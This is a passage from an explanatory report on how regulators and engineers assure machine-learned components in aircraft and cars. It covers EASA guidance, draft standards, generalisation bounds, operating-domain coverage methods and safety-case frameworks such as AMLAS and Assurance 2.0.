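7. They verify that the converted network still has the properties they established.
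8. They check independently that the data met the requirements and that the team used them correctly.
9. They test the component against its original requirements.

Converting the trained network to run in the aircraft can invalidate earlier evidence. If engineers round each weight from 32 bits to 8 to save memory, each weight can take only 256 values, and the network in the aircraft computes a slightly different function from the one they tested. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that the conversion preserve performance guarantees.

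EASA published its first guidance for learned components in April 2021. It described the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on samples "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). EASA calls its approach to this "learning assurance". The 2021 guidance covered Level 1 systems, which assist a person. An expanded version in March 2024 added Level 2 systems, which can decide or act under human oversight.

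EASA (2026) released a third version for comment in June 2026. It adds Level 3 (advanced automation), in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. It also covers reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions.

These concept papers are guidance, and a binding requirement needs a formal rule. EASA published its first proposal for such a rule, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is deliberately general, and a second will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue the second proposal in 2026.

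Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of 10 September, EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. A binding rule is therefore unlikely by December 2026. The first proposal covers only systems that assist or cooperate with people, so it would not be enough for an aircraft that lands without a pilot's oversight.

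Pilots have asked for a stricter approach: their association ECA considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Taken literally, this would exclude most deep networks, including some whose failures engineers can limit with a conventional monitor. But the demand is practical, because investigators need to find out why a system failed before they can correct it.

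### The unfinished standard and the American position

Regulators commonly accept industry standards as a way to comply with general rules. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been developing one for machine learning since 2019. SAE will call it ARP6983, and EUROCAE will call it ED-324.

EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on the draft standard in August 2025. At the time, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 2 October. EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page lists it as a draft, with a committee meeting on 7 December and a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases should follow in June 2027, so the first developers to use the standard may have to interpret it without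 them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has no equivalent of EASA's detailed proposal. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that "the industry lacks a method for the safety assurance of AI". The agency plans to apply its existing requirements where they work, start with lower-risk uses and adopt industry standards where appropriate. Existing rules require aircraft systems to perform their intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard, but they do not explain how to show this for a function that a network learned from pictures.

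The FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. Engineers can test a fixed network and install exactly the version they tested. If a network keeps adjusting its weights in flight, the version in use may never have passed a test. The FAA therefore wants separate methods for the two.

According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA also planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early and discuss a route to certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify AI systems with confidence.

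### The evidence EASA expects

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions that regulators can ask developers. The examples below apply some of them to a network that finds runways.

| Evidence | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|
| Operating domain | Daylight approaches in a stated range of distance, angle and visibility, with a list of excluded uses |
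| Suitable data | Labelled pictures from the whole of that domain, with records of how engineers selected them |
| Generalisation and robustness | Results on new runways, and on pictures with modest changes in light or sharpness |
| Safety assessment | The effect of a missed or misplaced runway on the aircraft, in normal and abnormal conditions |
| Monitoring in use | Records that would reveal declining accuracy, a changed camera or unfamiliar surroundings |

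The operating domain comes first because everything else depends on it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA also expects the domain to guide how developers select, collect and prepare data. If the written domain leaves out wet runways, developers are unlikely to notice that the training set has no images of them.

EASA wants the effort to match both the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system. That gives developers a reason to use the monitors and safety nets described earlier, which limit how much depends on the network. EASA's objective DM-08 calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness, but does not state how to demonstrate either, which leaves that to judgement.

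### What a generalisation bound says

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network can perform on new inputs than on the examples used to judge it.

If a single network is chosen in advance, its error rate on n random examples is usually close to its true error rate. The chance that the measured rate is more than t below the true rate is at most e^(−2nt²).

Training, however, selects one of M possible networks, and some of these may look good on the examples by luck. The chance that at least one of the M looks better than it is by more than t is at most M times the chance for a single network, or M × e^(−2nt²).

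Setting this chance equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ observed error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

Halving the margin takes four times as many examples, and a larger choice of networks increases it. M is a crude measure of the model's complexity, and is at most 2^b for a network whose weights total b bits.

The table gives the margin at 99% confidence. The network with 13,305 weights is the size of one of the ACAS Xu networks, and ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights. Each weight has 32 bits.

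| What engineers judge | Examples | Possible networks (M) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One finished network on new test pictures | 10,000 | 1 | 1.5 |
| The best of 100 finished networks on the same test pictures | 10,000 | 100 | 2.1 |
| A network with 13,305 weights on its own training examples | 1 million | 2^425,760 | 38 |
| ResNet-50 on its own training examples | 1.28 million | About 2^819,000,000 | About 1,490 |

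An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the last result is uninformative. Even the small network would need about 1.5 billion training examples to reduce its margin to one percentage point.

The bound is so loose because it covers every possible setting of the weights, including those that memorise the training examples and fail on everything else. Ordinary training rarely ends at such settings, but the formula does not account for this. More refined bounds are tighter. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained bounds of roughly 16% to 22% on the error rate of networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Those networks were wrong about 3% of the time, so even these bounds were several times too high.

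A separate test set gives a much tighter bound because engineers use it only after the network is fixed. The guarantee weakens if they reuse the same pictures to choose between versions. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set. In the table, comparing a hundred versions widens the margin only from 1.5 to 2.1 points, but developers must count every version that the test results influenced.

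Even a tight bound may be far too weak for safety. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 independent test pictures, a more exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.046% on its error rate, at 99% confidence. That could still mean one error in about 2,200 pictures, which a camera can record in little over a minute.

### Why the bound stops at the edge of the data

All these formulas assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service. Pictures from the same landing are not independent, which was also a problem for conformal prediction. If the 10,000 test pictures come from 50 landings, in the worst case they provide little more information than 50 independent examples. The margin for a single network would then be 21 percentage points instead of 1.5.

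A change of distribution is more serious because a larger sample does not help. If a network is wrong on 1% of 10,000 independent daytime pictures, the bound limits its true daytime error to about 2.5%. That limit does not apply once an airline also uses the network at night, even if developers test it on a billion more daytime pictures. Cima and colleagues therefore say that performance on unseen data cannot be guaranteed without first checking that inputs fit the intended distribution. Such a check can be difficult. The landing monitors that Dario and colleagues tested, for example, rejected many good pictures and accepted many bad ones.

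### Ten billion cells

Developers can rely less on such a check by collecting examples from the whole operating domain. They usually divide each parameter's range into bins and look for combinations of bins that are missing from the data. Ten parameters with ten bins each give 10^10 combinations, so a million test scenarios can cover at most one combination in 10,000. Testing every combination once, at one second per simulation, would take 317 years.

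Engineers can instead require tests to cover only combinations of two parameters at a time. Ten parameters form 45 pairs, and 121 well-chosen tests are enough to include every combination of bins for every pair. These tests would include a wet runway at night, which testing each condition alone could miss. But they would include at most 12% of the three-way combinations, so they would probably miss a failure that requires water, darkness and a crossing runway.

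EASA and Collins Aerospace explored checking coverage by dividing an operating domain into subspaces and confirming that each contained enough examples. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA and Collins demonstrated this method only for combinations of two categories, mission pattern and operating environment. The engineers judged the result by looking at a chart and did not specify how finely a developer should divide the domain.

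### Removing combinations that cannot matter

Stefani and colleagues, who work at the German Aerospace Center, propose a more systematic check. Engineers first merge parameters that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then remove combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety, and divide the remaining space into bins, with the size depending on how critical each parameter is. The test data must satisfy

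coverage = covered combinations / required combinations = 1.

A combination counts as covered if at least one test falls in it. The program lists the uncovered combinations, and engineers write new scenarios for them and repeat the check.

The case study used VerticalCAS, the system called VCAS in the safety-net study. Its parameters are the relative altitude, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until their closest approach and the previous advisory. Dividing these into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 bins gives about 55 million combinations. The researchers had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work, enough to cover at most 3.6% of the combinations.

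Engineers can use physics to rule out many of the combinations. Each aircraft climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet per minute, so two aircraft can approach each other vertically at no more than about 107 feet per second. In five seconds, they can close a gap of at most 533 feet. If a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically, an intruder more than 633 feet above or below cannot cause one when the closest approach is five seconds away. Engineers can therefore drop more than half of the 1,500-foot altitude range at that point, but none of it 20 seconds before the closest approach.

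The method reduced the space by about 60%. This is useful for five parameters but would help little with ten, where four billion combinations would still remain. Most of the reduction there would have to come from merging parameters, a step the case study did not need. The demonstration also used one bin instead of 32 for the intruder's vertical speed, so tests with a climbing intruder and a descending one can count as the same case.

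Engineers need to be careful about removing combinations when the component can change the outcome. Stefani and colleagues consider whether two aircraft are converging or moving apart when they judge how critical an encounter is. But even when the aircraft are moving apart, a faulty network could advise a climbing pilot to descend towards the other aircraft. If engineers exclude diverging encounters because the aircraft would stay apart without an advisory, they also exclude the tests that could reveal this fault.

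Full coverage does not prove correct behaviour, as Stefani and colleagues acknowledge. The braking function with a hole at 30.5 metres passed a test in every one-metre bin, so its coverage score would have been 1. Coverage is more useful for finding neglected conditions than for certifying those engineers have tested.

### Deriving the domain from the data

Engineers can only cover a domain they have described, but the relationships between its parameters are often hard to write down. A safe landing speed, for example, depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* proposes deriving the description from recorded conditions.

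Each recorded point receives a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and fades with distance. If α_i(x) is the value of the i-th function at a condition x, the combined score is

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − α_i(x)).

If two nearby records give x the values 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. With a threshold of 0.7, x is inside the domain, although neither record alone would put it there. Engineers set the threshold using held-out records and a chosen rate of false exclusions, much as conformal prediction sets a margin. If they also have examples of conditions that must be outside the domain, the program narrows the functions near those examples until every example scores below a stricter limit.

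This method follows the data more closely than drawing the smallest convex shape around all the points. If an aircraft has flown in light wind at any visibility and in strong wind only in clear air, a convex shape can include moderately strong wind in poor visibility, a combination nobody recorded. The same records always produce the same domain, whatever their order, so a regulator can reproduce it. The researchers tested the method on synthetic problems and one real aviation case. They left out neural detectors of unfamiliar conditions because such a detector would itself need training data, an operating domain and a safety argument.

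The derived domain describes where data exist, which is different from where the network works. If the records have the same gap as the taxiing pictures that He and Schumann examined, the domain will omit entries halfway along the runway. This helps if the airline then forbids such entries, but it does not make them safe. The method also uses parameters that people chose, such as wind or visibility. If Ryan and McDermid are right that other features determine how hard a picture is for a network, records that cover the chosen parameters densely can still leave a gap in those features.

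### Known and unknown hazards on the road

Road standards deal more directly with situations that nobody has thought of. ISO 21448, published in 2022, concerns hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or abilities are inadequate. It complements ISO 26262, which deals mainly with faults. A camera blinded by low sun may have no broken part, and yet the car can fail to see a lorry. ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four groups:

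| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | A clean stop sign in daylight that the car handles in tests | An unusual junction that the car would handle, though nobody has tested it |
| Unsafe | Low sun that blinds the camera | A combination of dust, a pale van and a bend that nobody has considered |

Developers must analyse and reduce the known unsafe scenarios, search for unknown ones, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They cannot count unknown scenarios directly, but they can use the Good-Turing method to estimate how often new ones will appear. The chance that the next scenario encountered is of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of encounters.

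Suppose testers classify 100,000 encounters and find 50 kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 50/100,000, or 0.05%. A car with 100 encounters an hour would meet a new kind about every 20 hours. The developer cannot tell from this estimate how many of the new encounters will be dangerous. The estimate is also valid only if future driving resembles past driving and testers can recognise new kinds of encounter. For example, testers who file every stopped bus under "parked vehicle" would not count a stopped school bus as new.

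A developer can also know about a scenario and still fail to handle it. Uber's jaywalkers and Waymo's cones and school buses are all known hazards, so stricter tests of those situations would have been more useful than a search for unknown ones.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage datasets as carefully as other parts of the design, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification has much in common with EASA's learning assurance, and it also leaves developers to justify how much data is enough.

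UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole autonomous product and the company's safety case for it. It lists many hazards and weaknesses for developers to consider, and it requires an independent assessment. It does not prescribe particular road tests or a maximum crash rate.

UL 4600 also uses safety performance indicators to check the safety case against service records. For example, a company that claims its cars enter fewer than 1% of the closed lanes they encounter would measure that rate in use. If the rate is 3%, that part of the safety case is false and the company must revise it, even if nobody has been hurt. This is more demanding than waiting for the crash rate to rise.

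### Approval before or after use

These standards are usually voluntary. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before sale. Its investigations of Tesla and Waymo therefore began only after incidents on the road.

The UN's global rules for automated driving, adopted in 2026, bring road vehicle regulation closer to the aviation model. A manufacturer must have a safety management system and a safety case, which authorities or their technical experts examine alongside track and road tests. After approval, the manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles and report safety problems. The general standard is that the system should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, which is harder to meet than matching the average driver.

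The rules take two legal forms. One is a regulation for countries such as Japan and EU members, whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale. The other is for countries such as the United States, which can adapt the text to their own system. Under the type-approval treaty, countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of a new regulation, so the regulation was probably not yet in force in early December 2026. Once it is in force, an authority that reads a safety case will still face the same question as EASA about how much evidence covers an untested condition.

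### Making an argument state its doubts

In a safety case, developers can at least identify the conditions their evidence does not cover. AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, helps developers build a safety case for a machine-learned component. It has six stages: defining the component's safety role, setting its requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At each stage, the developer produces evidence and uses a standard pattern of claims to write part of the safety argument.

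For a pedestrian detector, the first stage might produce the claim that the car will not hit a pedestrian who crosses in front of it. The next stage turns this into a measurable requirement, such as detecting at least 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres. In the data stage, developers must then justify that the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced for that requirement. AMLAS marks where in the argument a reader should ask for further reasons for confidence. If the pictures contain no wheelchair users, the gap appears beside the claim about completeness instead of being hidden by an overall accuracy figure.

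Assurance 2.0, developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, puts more emphasis on trying to refute the argument. Reviewers write down specific doubts, called defeaters, and link each one to the claim it could undermine. One defeater might be that all the test pictures come from dry cities. The developer has to answer it with new evidence, change the claim or design, or record it as a remaining doubt and justify accepting it. The aim is an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

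Recording doubts also shows how quickly they add up, which a reader might not notice in a diagram of well-supported claims. Suppose a top claim depends on ten smaller claims, and an assessor is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Without that assumption, the assessor can be sure only that the chance is at least 50%, because the ten doubts of 5% could add up to 50%.

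However, the percentages are often guesses, and a neat structure can make them look more reliable than they are. A developer can also fill a safety case with easy doubts and answer all of them. Neither method ensures that anyone will think of the right defeater, and engineers who overlooked a condition when writing the requirements are likely to overlook it again when they review the argument.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case completed the previous year had failed to identify the serious fire risk. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case largely as paperwork to confirm that belief.

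The Nimrod case counts against weak review more than against structured arguments, since the same engineers could have overlooked the risk in an ordinary report. When an argument states its doubts explicitly, an independent reviewer can test them. But the reviewer needs access to the data and the network as well as the diagram, because a box labelled "test data cover the operating domain" looks the same whether the pictures come from 22 runways or 2,000.
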